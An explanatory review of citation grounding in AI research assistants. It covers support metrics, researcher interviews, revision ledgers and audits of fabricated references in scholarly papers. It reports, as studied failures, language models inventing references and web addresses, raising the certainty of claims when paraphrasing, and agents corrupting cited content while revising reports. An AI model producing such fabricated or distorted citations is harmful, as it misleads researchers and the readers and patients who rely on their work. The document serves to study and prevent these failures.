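# Citation Grounding in AI Research Assistants: Human Verification, Human Feedback and Researcher Control

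## What it takes to ground a claim in a source

An AI research assistant finds, reads and summarises scholarly or web sources and writes answers with citations. Some assistants answer a single question in a paragraph, while deep-research agents run many searches on their own and return a long cited report. The citations let readers check the text. Citation grounding means linking a generated claim (one checkable statement, usually a sentence or part of one) to a specific source passage that supports it.

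Human authors often get this wrong too. Editors distinguish a citation error, such as a misspelled name or a wrong page number, from a quotation error, where the source does not support what the author attributes to it. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies of some 32,000 quotations and estimated that 16.9% contained an error of content, with 8.0% seriously misrepresenting the source. In one of the milder errors, "42 abscesses in 40 patients" became 42 patients. The pooled rate, about one in six, provides a human baseline for judging AI assistants. It has stayed flat since the 1980s, though rates vary considerably between studies.

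### Five questions about one citation

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one narcotic. Among the recipients with no history of addiction, they found four reasonably well documented cases of it. Later authors cited the letter for the far broader claim that opioids rarely cause addiction, including in people who take them at home for chronic pain. In the same journal in 2017, Leung and colleagues traced 608 citations of the letter. About 72% used it as evidence that addiction was rare, and about 81% left out that the patients were in hospital. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,700 Google Scholar citations of the letter by September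 2026.

To test one of those citations, a reader would first check whether the cited work exists. The letter does, but a fabricated reference would fail this check because it cites a work that does not exist. According to *GhostCite* (2026), language models produce fabricated references by combining likely author names, venues and technical terms in the rigid format of a bibliography entry.

Whether the reader can open the work is a separate matter. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) test this automatically by fetching each cited web address. A fetch can fail because of a paywall, a timeout or a deleted page, so a dead link is weak evidence of fabrication, but it does stop the reader from checking anything else. Until the journal put its full archive online in 2010, the opioid letter was available only in the printed issue, and many people who cited it may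 never have read it.

Next comes the topic. The letter concerns narcotics and addiction, so it passes, and a reader who stopped at this point would be satisfied.

A source supports a claim when a reader of the cited passage would agree that it establishes the claim as worded. Porter and Jick's 1980 letter supports the claim "Four documented cases of addiction among 11,882 hospital patients who received narcotics", but not "Addiction is rare in patients who take opioids for chronic pain", although the reference would be identical. CBS News quoted a sentence citing the letter, taken from a 2017 analysis of its citations, which said that patients with pain and no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". Jick said that the letter covered only short-term use in hospital and had no bearing on long-term use outside it.

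A claim can pass all of these tests and still be stronger than the evidence as a whole. Suppose that instead of the letter, a writer cites a later paper that misread it. That paper does assert that addiction rarely develops in people with painful conditions, so the citation supports the claim as worded. Only a look at other studies would expose the problem. *Prevalence of problematic pharmaceutical opioid use in patients with chronic non-cancer pain* (2024) pooled 148 studies and estimated that 9.3% of such patients on opioids had dependence or opioid use disorder, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.7% to 14.8%. The studies disagreed strongly, so the estimate calls for caution. Still, the letter's four cases in 11,882 patients come to about 0.03%, and the gap between the two figures suggests how little could be learned about chronic pain from the hospital records. Whether a claim fits the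 evidence as a whole also changes with time, since nobody writing in 1985 had those 148 studies to consult.

### A test for support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) gives the most widely used definition of support, in a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). The definition applies to a standalone proposition *s*, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once the time *t* is fixed. Along with *s*, the system supplies *P*, a set of parts of a document collection, such as one paragraph of Wikipedia. The pair (*s*, *t*) is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

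Their running example is a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968. The sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" is attributable to that paragraph, even though the paragraph never mentions his age, because a hearer can calculate it from the two dates. Before judging the sentence "He was 25 years old", an annotator must use the conversation to fill in who "he" is and when he was 25.

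So a source can support a claim that takes some inference to reach, though sensible people differ on how much inference to allow. Rashkin and colleagues describe a source that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer has to know that those films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim refers to the theatrical editions. The opioid case is easier, because no arithmetic or common knowledge leads from short hospital stays to years of treatment at home. The statement "According to Porter and Jick, opioids rarely addict patients with chronic pain" is therefore false.

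A sentence can be fully attributable to a bad paper, because AIS does not assess the quality of the source or the truth of the claim, which require other measures.

### Citation recall and citation precision

AIS applies to one statement at a time. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures for scoring a whole answer, which human annotators then applied. Citation recall is the share of sentences that are fully supported by their citations, and citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. Across four commercial search engines in early 2023, recall averaged 51.5% and precision averaged 74.5%. A month later, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automated the measures for the ALCE benchmark, and many later papers use the automated versions.

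ALCE splits an answer into sentences, each of which may cite several 100-word passages. It then uses a language model trained to recognise entailment in place of the hearer. The function φ(*P*, *s*) is 1 if the model predicts that passage *P* entails sentence *s*, and 0 otherwise.

- A sentence has a recall of 1 if it cites at least one passage and φ = 1 for all its cited passages joined together. Otherwise its recall is 0. The answer's recall is the average over sentences.
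- A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". It is irrelevant when it fails to support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations support it without help. The answer's precision is the average over citations.

Take an answer of three sentences. Sentence 1 cites A and B, and A suffices alone while B does not. Sentence 2 cites C, which does not support it. Sentence 3 cites D and E, which suffice only together. Sentences 1 and 3 have a recall of 1 and sentence 2 has a recall of 0, so recall is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. Precision needs a check of each citation:

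| Citation | Does its sentence have full support? | Does it suffice alone? | Do the sentence's other citations suffice without it? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | 1 |
| B | yes | no | yes | 0 |
| C | no | no | there are none | 0 |
| D | yes | no | no | 1 |
| E | yes | no | no | 1 |

The total is 3 out of 5. D and E each count because the sentence would not be fully supported if either were removed. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that credits cycling with better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol, where one cited page covers the heart and another covers cholesterol. If B had also been enough on its own, it would have scored 1 too, because Gao and colleagues chose not to penalise redundant sources, since human writers often add them for important claims.

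Reporting both recall and precision makes it harder to inflate either one. An answer that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall and very low precision. In practice, systems trade one for the other. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares two ways of adding citations to the same answers by Llama-3.1-70B. When Llama added them itself, recall was 61.4% and precision 58.1%. When a much smaller adapted model added them, recall fell to 54.8% and precision rose to 65.9%. The harmonic mean of recall and precision, the usual summary score, was almost identical for the two methods, so reporting it alone would have hidden the difference.

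The rules also allow no partial credit. A sentence with one small unsupported detail scores 0, the same as a sentence with no basis, and so does a citation that supports half of such a sentence. High scores also don't make an answer useful. A system that copied the top search result and cited it would do almost perfectly on both measures, which is why ALCE scores fluency and correctness too.

### Retrieval, human feedback and model judges

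Most research assistants rely on retrieval-augmented generation. When asked a question, the system searches a collection or the web, places the best-matching passages in the model's input, and has the model write its answer from them. Alternatively, the model can answer from its training, and the system can look for citations afterwards. Gao and colleagues tested both methods with the same ChatGPT model on ambiguous factual questions. The answers were about equally correct (40.4% of the expected short answers with retrieval, 38.3% without), but citation recall was 73.6% with retrieval and 26.7% when the system attached passages afterwards. Retrieval limits fabrication but does not eliminate it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models given real web search results still invented 3–13% of the web addresses they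 cited.

People's judgements can shape an AI research assistant during training or use. In training, developers ask people to rate answers or choose between them, then adjust the model towards what they prefer, often using a reward model that predicts those preferences. During use, a researcher rejects a source, narrows a claim or rewrites a heading, and the system revises the current work. Feedback in training affects every later user, but the raters don't know a particular researcher's standards. The researcher's own feedback during use is specific to their work, though giving it takes time. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and how helpful people judged the answers to be, so training on general preference could plausibly make citations worse.

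The entailment model in ALCE is a model judge, a language model that assesses whether a source supports a claim or whether an answer is good. Judges make it practical to score thousands of citations, and a system can also use one while producing an answer. When Gao and colleagues sampled four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatically scored recall, recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8%. The same judge picked and graded the answers, which could have inflated the gain, but human evaluators also found an improvement. Onweller and colleagues list known biases of judges that compare or grade answers, including preferences for answers in a certain position, longer answers and the judge's own output. The opioid letter suggests another risk. A judge that gave much weight to its title, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", could accept the claim that the letter's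 text does not support.

### Overreliance and the cost of checking

Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat it as a behaviour, distinct from trust. A researcher who distrusts an assistant but pastes its faulty paragraph into a manuscript just before a deadline has still overrelied on it. The opposite failure, underreliance, means ignoring output that is right. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute much unchecked acceptance to limited time and attention.

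*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies into those that get users to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. The second group includes rationales, which tell the user why the system gave an output or chose a source. A rationale for the opioid letter might read "chosen because it reports addiction rates among patients given narcotics". That would be accurate, but it wouldn't help the reader notice the word "hospitalized". *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that explanations often fail because people weigh the value of a right answer against the effort of finding it. On this account, an explanation that doesn't change that effort wouldn't change their behaviour. *VArify* (2026) points out that citations can even add to the effort if the user has to review many sources. ALCE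 uses short passages partly because a person can verify 100 words more easily than a whole web page.

Fang and colleagues report that the average paper at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction, had about 15 citations in the 1980s and more than 80 in 2024. Checking 80 citations at five minutes each, which is quick for finding and reading the relevant passage, would take nearly seven hours. Someone other than the person who added the citations does most of this work, and the reviewers Fang and colleagues interviewed gave it low priority.

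When nobody checks a citation, the harm falls on people who never see it. Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024), in *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, found 3,666 documents in an archive of opioid litigation that cited 15 scientific articles, including the 1980 letter, in support of five inaccurate claims. Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, gave its sales staff a template for answering doctors' worries about addiction. The template cited the letter and misstated how long the patients had taken the drugs. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, doubt that the letter alone had a profound effect on clinical care. It was one of many references that doctors had little time to look up, and their patients bore the risk.

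## Six design goals drawn from interviews with researchers

Researchers who use AI for literature reviews do most of this checking alone, often with several tools at once. In *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025), from the University of Notre Dame and IBM Research, asked eight academics how they do it. The participants were four computer scientists, two biologists, a political scientist and a doctoral student in English, all of whom already used generative AI for research writing. Each gave a Zoom interview of about 40 minutes and could show the interviewer how they worked with a chatbot. The team then used thematic analysis, labelling recurring points in the transcripts and grouping them into themes. From these themes it drew six design goals for future AI research assistants and sketched a system that would meet them.

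### Checking by hand

The interviewees didn't trust citations from a model. They described invented papers and journals, and findings credited to the wrong study. One biologist, who called the models "a daily toolkit", also said "I wish I could trust it, but I can't." Few of the eight would let an unsupervised model draft a related-work section (the part of a paper that places it among earlier studies).

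Their reviews followed a repeating cycle. The researcher gives the model a prompt or a few starting papers, the model suggests others, and the researcher confirms that they fit the topic. The model summarises the papers, and the researcher compares the summaries with the originals. Then the model drafts or polishes some text, and the researcher rereads it to check that the meaning hasn't changed. Each cycle therefore includes three checks, often in different tools. The biologist copied titles from ChatGPT into Google Scholar to see whether the papers existed. For summaries, some interviewees preferred SciSpace or NotebookLM, which tie their answers to particular PDFs.

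This workflow kept no record of what interviewees had checked. Some also deliberately split their work across many chats, because earlier paragraphs in a conversation can influence new ones. Afterwards they had no list of the sources they had confirmed and no way to tell whether a sentence had changed since they checked it.

### Citations that drift when a model rewrites the text

Nogueira and colleagues regard this last problem as the main bottleneck, ahead of writing quality. When a model rewrites a paragraph, it can attach a citation to a phrase the source doesn't support, or leave the citation in place but change the surrounding wording so much that the source no longer supports it. In both cases the citation has drifted, and the researcher's earlier check is no longer valid. The interviewees tried to prevent drift with instructions such as "preserve the author's intent". The biologist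 also told ChatGPT to leave their style alone, because otherwise it produced "generalist text without a soul".

The interview paper doesn't report how many of the eight had seen citations drift, but later experiments measured how often rewriting changes a claim. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase single-sentence scientific findings. A model judge, which the team had compared with 129 human annotators, decided whether each paraphrase sounded more or less certain than the original. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of paraphrases changed the certainty. Across paraphrases and newspaper-style rewrites, three models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while the other two raised and lowered it about equally often. The annotators often disagreed about certainty, so some of these shifts are probably slight. Adding three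 instructions like those the interviewees used, including one to preserve certainty, reduced the average rate of such changes only from 50.6% to 40.1%.

A model can change a claim even when asked only to correct grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready" for them, and Claude Haiku's grammar edit removed the "perhaps". The experiment shows changes of meaning, but it has no bearing on citations because the essays were opinion pieces.

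In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five deep-research agents from 2025 to revise their own reports, and examined the citations. The agents made over 90% of the requested edits but damaged 16–28% of the content they had already covered. When the request concerned only the format, such as adding bullet points, the share of cited claims that were supported fell from 63.6% to 43.7% for OpenAI's agent on one set of questions. It fell only 2.2 points for an open agent called DR Tulu on the same set, so the size of the loss depends a good deal on the system. Longer editing sessions add to the damage. According to *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), the best models of spring 2026 had corrupted an average of a quarter of a document's content after 20 interactions.

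### The goals

Nogueira and colleagues propose that a research assistant should:

1. organise papers the way the discipline does, for instance as a map of methods and themes;
2. compare papers in a short, structured form, and judge their relevance by citation context, venue and author expertise as well as topic;
3. link each statement to the passage it came from, and let the researcher verify it through every revision;
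4. write in the researcher's own style and follow the conventions of the field;
5. help the researcher ask clearer questions, and explain why it gave a particular output;
6. use a language model as a judge of factual consistency, valid citations and stable meaning at each step.

Linking each statement to a passage is the goal that most directly addresses the complaints about drift. The link has to lead to a particular paragraph, figure or results section, and the system should show what role the idea played there. Anyone who followed such a link to the 1980 opioid letter would have seen the word "hospitalized". Similarly, the biologist adds "according to the author" to prompts because the model otherwise mixes in its own interpretation. The system should also keep a version history and warn the researcher when a paraphrase moves away from the original claim.

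A link between a claim and its source can survive rewriting if the model is required to keep it. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) gives the model a list of claims, each with a short label, and requires it to end every sentence with the labels of the claims it used. Software then looks up the source passage for each label. A second model checks whether the passages support the whole sentence, and then whether they support each fact in it, which catches extra clauses added by the first model. If a sentence still fails after a limited number of repairs, the system drops it. It is less clear whether researchers would use such links. In a test of *PaperTrail* (2026) with 26 researchers, links between claims and evidence lowered their trust in a model's answers but did not change how they edited those answers.

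The goal of guided interaction came from the long prompts that interviewees wrote to get accurate results. Nogueira and colleagues want a system that handles ordinary questions, suggests better ones and gives a rationale for its output. One of the computer scientists wanted to know why a paper was relevant and where it fitted in the field, and suspected that Google Scholar ranked some papers highly just because they had many citations. A system could answer part of that from its own records, with reasons a researcher can verify, such as "you pinned this paper" or "it shares a dataset with your study". If a model composes the explanation instead, somebody has to check that text too. The goal as written allows both kinds of rationale.

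### The paper graph, the revision ledger and the guidance panel

The proposed system begins with a paper graph, a network in which each node is a paper and each link represents a citation, a similar method, a shared dataset or a related concept. To build it, the system searches for related work using the researcher's question, notes and reference papers. It ranks the results by a score that combines content similarity, citation importance, venue quality and author expertise. Each paper gets a card with its methods, main results and relation to the researcher's idea. The researcher controls what the model may cite by pinning the papers worth keeping and removing the others before the system drafts from what is left.

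Once there is a draft, the revision ledger records every edit to keep meanings and citations consistent across versions. A guidance panel beside the text shows which papers or preferences influenced an output, shows warnings from the ledger and the model judge, and prompts the researcher to accept or reject changes to claims and citations. It may also flag a gap, such as a missing baseline or an omitted metric that most other studies report.

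The paper describes the draft's citations too loosely. Every entry in the comparison tables links to a source paragraph, but each sentence in the draft links only to "one or more sources". The opioid letter would meet that requirement because it is a real source on the right topic. The paper also doesn't specify how the ledger would detect drift or how large a change should trigger a warning.

### An invented example

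The study in the example below is invented, and the example fills in details that Nogueira and colleagues leave open. Suppose source A followed 212 nursing students for six weeks and reported that those who used spaced flashcards "may have retained more terms".

| Stage | Sentence in the manuscript | What the ledger holds |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Spaced flashcards may help nursing students remember terms for six weeks (source A). | A link to the results paragraph of source A, and the researcher's approval |
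| Rewrite, after the request "make this flow better" | Spaced flashcards help students remember terms in the short term and cost little to introduce (source A). | Both versions, and a comparison of the new one with the paragraph |
| Drift warning | The rewritten sentence, with a flag | Four problems: "may" and "nursing" are missing, "for six weeks" has become "in the short term", and the paragraph doesn't mention cost |
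| Researcher's decision | Spaced flashcards may help nursing students remember terms in the short term (source A). | Two words restored, "in the short term" accepted, the claim about cost deleted |

The researcher accepts one change, because "in the short term" is a fair description of six weeks in this review. The same wording would be too vague in a review that compared six weeks with six months. Software can flag that the exact time limit is missing, but the researcher has to decide whether it matters.

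The example works because the ledger compares the new sentence with the source. If it had compared each version only with the previous one, it would not have flagged a mistake carried over from the first draft, and it might have passed a series of small changes that added up to a large one. Belem and colleagues saw changes build up like this when models repeatedly paraphrased sentences from radiology reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one round and 40% after five.

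Too many warnings would also be a problem. At the rates in that experiment, a ledger that flagged every change in certainty would interrupt the researcher at about half of the paraphrased findings. Researchers would soon start dismissing the warnings, so a usable ledger needs some way to rank drift by how much it matters, which the six goals don't include.

### Ledgers that other teams have built

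Nogueira and colleagues planned to build a prototype and test it for faithfulness, stable edits and user trust. Neither the prototype nor any test results seem to have appeared by December 2026, but other teams have built systems with similar parts.

*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) comes closest to the revision ledger. It records 13 fields for each claim in a manuscript, including the claim's exact wording, evidence, approval status, approval time and revision history. A claim can't enter the final text until the author approves it, and any edit that adds a number, a comparison or a citation sends the claim back for another check. The system relies on instructions to an ordinary chatbot, so it works only as well as the model follows them and the author maintains the record.

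The team tested some of these rules by asking two OpenAI models to make carefully hedged paragraphs "more polished and compelling". A revision counted as drifted if it added an unsupported number or a superlative, or removed a hedge. All 45 revisions drifted without the rules, and 28 of 45 drifted with them. The rules stopped the models from adding superlatives, but the models still removed hedges. The test used a small number of invented paragraphs, and Jha and colleagues call the result preliminary.

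*PaperJury* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026), which reviews and edits computer science papers before submission, leaves less to the model. It first extracts the paper's central claims and freezes them, so later edits may improve the wording or the support but may not change the claims. Models do the reading and drafting, while ordinary program code keeps the ledger, applies the edits and decides when to stop. The system hands some problems back to the author, such as a complaint that only a new experiment could settle.

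Experts audited PaperJury's edits to 12 papers and found 4 of 161 unsafe (2.5%). The rate was 11% for a system in which a model judged the problems and decided when to stop, and 24% for a plain rewriter. On a subset of six papers, removing the frozen claims raised PaperJury's rate from 2.9% to 11.2%. These results are good evidence that a ledger can protect claims during editing, at least when software enforces it. They are weaker evidence about citations, because PaperJury protects a manuscript's claims and isn't designed to compare each citation with the cited paper.

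### How far eight interviews reach

Interviews with eight people can reveal a problem, but they can easily miss others. If one researcher in ten had a particular need, a random sample of eight would include nobody with that need 43% of the time. This sample also wasn't random. All eight had used ChatGPT and had at least a year's experience with such models, and half worked in computer science. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that they studied early adopters and that researchers in other disciplines, with other standards of evidence, may have further needs. The sample also leaves out people who tried these tools and gave up on them.

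A second study used a different method and reached similar conclusions about trust and checking. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) watched 15 researchers, 11 of them doctoral students, think aloud as they worked for 60 to 90 minutes. The participants explored papers in Research Rabbit, which maps citation networks, and summarised them in Elicit, which uses language models. The team grouped its observations under accountability (who answers for a claim), transparency (whether a researcher can see where information came from and how the tool selected it) and trust (willingness to rely on the tool despite uncertainty).

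Eight of the 15 interviewees repeatedly checked names, years and citations by hand. Trust was fragile for 11, who had to rebuild it through further checks. Nine complained that they couldn't see where results came from or how the tool had chosen them. A neuroscience student said one citation was surely real but had "no connection" to the question. That complaint supports using passage links, since checking that the paper exists wouldn't have revealed the problem.

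Participants also raised two concerns that the six goals don't address. Seven said that the tools sounded equally confident whether or not a clear answer existed, and none of the goals includes showing the system's level of confidence. Two worried about what happens to unpublished ideas in their prompts. The system that Nogueira and colleagues sketch would collect more such ideas, since it takes in research questions, private notes and earlier drafts.

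Gautam and colleagues chose the tasks themselves and studied only the early stages of research, before writing begins. Their study therefore supports the interview findings on distrust and repeated checking, but provides no evidence about drift or the value of a ledger.

### Ranking papers by reputation

The paper graph ranks papers partly by venue and author, as the interviewees wanted. They said a well-known author or a prestigious journal helped them judge a paper's relevance. All 15 participants in the think-aloud study also relied on signs of credibility, looking first for authors they recognised. Those who didn't know the authors looked at the methods, citation count and venue.

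Nogueira and colleagues warn that building these habits into software could reinforce existing hierarchies. They cite research on how recognition goes to those who already have it, how science undervalues women's contributions, and how elite English-speaking institutions concentrate authority. A ranking formula that favors famous names affects every review its users write, not just one researcher's. The team suggests showing the weights, letting users change them and auditing the results regularly.

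A paper's reputation can also mislead readers about whether it supports a claim. A score that rewards venue and citations would put the opioid letter near the top of a search on opioids and addiction, although many authors who cited it misread it.

### The same model as writer and judge

The interviews give the least support to the goal of using a model as a judge. Nogueira and colleagues base it on the findings that researchers distrust generated citations, have no record of their checks, and verify at every stage. No researcher quoted under those findings asks for a model to take over the checking. Researchers who distrust generated citations might also distrust a model's approval of them.

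A judge may also repeat the writer's mistakes. In the flashcard example, a model that misses the word "nursing" while rewriting could miss it again while judging, and so could a different model trained on similar text. The researcher makes the final decision in this framework, but the warnings influence what they check, and a missed error produces no warning. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) describes a ledger that sends doubtful claims to the author. On the paper's benchmark, the ledger caught 88.5% of the cases that needed review, leaving about one in nine unflagged.

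Both working systems limit the judge for this reason. Wang and colleagues argue that whatever proposes a change is the worst candidate to certify that the work is finished, so PaperJury uses program code to count the votes of several model jurors and decide when to stop. Jha and colleagues let a model reviewer comment on a claim but never approve it. Neither arrangement catches an error that every model misses. To find such errors, a researcher would have to check the sources for some of the sentences without warnings, which brings back some of the manual checking that the interviewees hoped to avoid.

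## Fabricated references in published papers

Before chatbots, few papers cited works that didn't exist, and journals mostly assumed that authors had checked their own references. Journals largely kept that assumption after late 2022, when authors gained tools that can invent a convincing reference in seconds. The years since then are an imperfect natural experiment in what happens when references often go unchecked. Many authors do check theirs, and no group of papers stayed free of AI, so researchers have to compare recent papers with older ones.

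### An audit of 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and humanities), and from a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, a library of peer-reviewed biomedical articles.

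The team checked each reference by its title. Software first searched for the title in an index built from two large databases, allowing for small differences in wording, and matched 95.1% of references. A language model then discarded entries that weren't academic works and repaired titles that the software had misread, which left 1.54% without a match. The team searched Google Scholar for these and accepted a reference if the search returned a matching record or if several papers had cited a work with that title.

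Real references can also go unmatched, because of odd formatting or sources that the databases don't cover, and papers from 2020 already contained some. The team therefore measures how far the unmatched share has risen above its level before chatbots and attributes the excess to language models, without declaring any particular reference fake. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, or about 12,700 fabricated references in one month. Assuming the trend continued to December, the team estimated 146,932 for all of 2025.

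Nearly two-thirds of the monthly figure comes from PubMed Central, and must have been scaled up from the 10% sample. If real references became harder to match after 2022, the method would count the increase in unmatched references as fabrication. Two findings suggest that this isn't the main cause of the rise. The rise appears in all four collections, which differ in field and format, and on arXiv it is larger in subfields where abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). The method can also undercount, because a test based on titles misses references that give a real title with invented authors. Zhao and colleagues regard their total as a lower bound.

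The steepest growth began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The team suggests that people may have started using assistants that search the web and compile citations by themselves.

The increase is spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few very bad ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more rose by only 0.1. One would expect this if authors accept some of a chatbot's suggestions without checking them all. Rates are highest in the social sciences and computer science, and among small teams and newer authors. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than last authors on comparable papers.

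The invented references often credit real scientists, who had on average 69% more publications than those credited in comparable genuine references. A familiar name is therefore poor evidence that a reference is real, although the researchers in the think-aloud study looked for familiar names first.

### What moderators and journals let through

Zhao and colleagues also obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators don't audit reference lists, so they probably rejected these manuscripts for other faults. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references were in manuscripts they accepted.

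Peer review removed few of the remaining fabricated references. The team checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. Some of the others may have disappeared only because the authors shortened the reference list. Fabrication rates were markedly lower in the top tenth of journals by impact and markedly higher in the bottom tenth, with no steady trend in between.

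### The smaller count in *The Lancet*

In May 2026 *The Lancet* published a research letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, who had checked papers in PubMed Central by a different method. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that the study covered 2.47 million open-access papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026, with 125.6 million references. The team verified only the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each record.

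Software compared the details in each of these references with the record under its number, filtered out harmless mismatches, and searched four databases for the remaining titles. The team classed a reference as fabricated if no database had the work, and as a reference error if the work existed under another number. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the system's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references flagged as fabricated may be real. The team didn't estimate how many fabricated references the system missed.

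Those 4,046 references appeared in 2,810 papers, and most of these papers had only one or two. The letter reports the growth in two units:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter only) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The widely reported "12-fold" rise is measured in the second unit and covers 2023 to the end of 2025. In one cancer-journal paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references the team could check were fabricated. The team also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts, so careless use of chatbots may not be the only cause. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

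The letter's figure of 4,046 isn't directly comparable with the larger audit's 146,932. The letter counts individual references over three years in one library, while the audit's figure is a statistical excess for one year, extrapolated across four collections. Their rates for PubMed Central also differ. At about 39 verified references per paper, the letter's rate for late 2025 is roughly 0.013% of references, about a twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for August.

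The identifiers probably explain much of that gap. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed number, so a fabricated reference could enter the letter's pool only if it carried another paper's number or an invented one. Many others were presumably among the 23% of references that the team excluded. Both teams date the sharp rise to mid-2024, so the trend is much more certain than the total.

### What authors and reviewers say they do

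The same pattern appears at conferences. For *GhostCite*, a team from Nankai and Tsinghua universities searched 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security and checked every suspicious reference by hand. In 2025, 1.61% of papers had an invalid reference (an untraceable work or a seriously wrong entry), up from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years.

To find out why nobody had caught these fabricated references, the team surveyed researchers and received 97 responses. It dropped three that were internally inconsistent, leaving 94. Many questions went to only some respondents, so the percentages are based on groups of very different sizes.

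| Answer | Group | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Have copied a bibliography entry from the internet without checking it | all respondents | 39 of 94 (41.5%) |
| Have cited a paper suggested by AI without reading its full text | AI users | 13 of 75 (17.3%) |
| Find that at least a fifth of the references a chatbot suggests don't exist | AI users | 31 of 75 (41.3%) |
| Don't check references carefully when reviewing | reviewers | 23 of 30 (76.7%) |
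| Have never suspected fake references in a submission | reviewers | 24 of 30 (80.0%) |
| Hold authors primarily responsible for checking | all respondents | 86 of 94 (91.5%) |

The figures for reviewers are the least certain. Even if the 30 reviewers had been a random sample, the true share who don't check carefully could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%. The sample wasn't random, because the team recruited through social media and emails to authors and reviewers. People also tend to overstate their own diligence. Of the 75 AI users, 65 said they always verify a perfect-looking reference from an AI tool, which seems inconsistent with the number of respondents who copy entries unchecked.

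The answers do suggest how a fabricated reference survives: reviewers leave the job to authors, and some authors don't do it.

### Penalties at arXiv and warnings at conferences

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. FlowingData (2026) quotes the announcement by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section. It gives the reason for the ban as "we can't trust anything in the paper". Under arXiv's code of conduct, everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they were produced. CERN Courier (2026) lists what counts as evidence, including citations of non-existent papers and comments that the model left in the text. The Next Web calls the ban the first formal penalty of this kind from a major preprint platform.

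A missing paper doesn't always prove that a model wrote the reference. *GhostCite* describes a 2022 security paper, published before ChatGPT existed, that cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" from a 2021 conference whose proceedings contain no such paper. To apply the rule fairly, moderators will need more than one failed search, and they would have to check a great many references. Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcome the ban but doubt that anyone can police it at scale.

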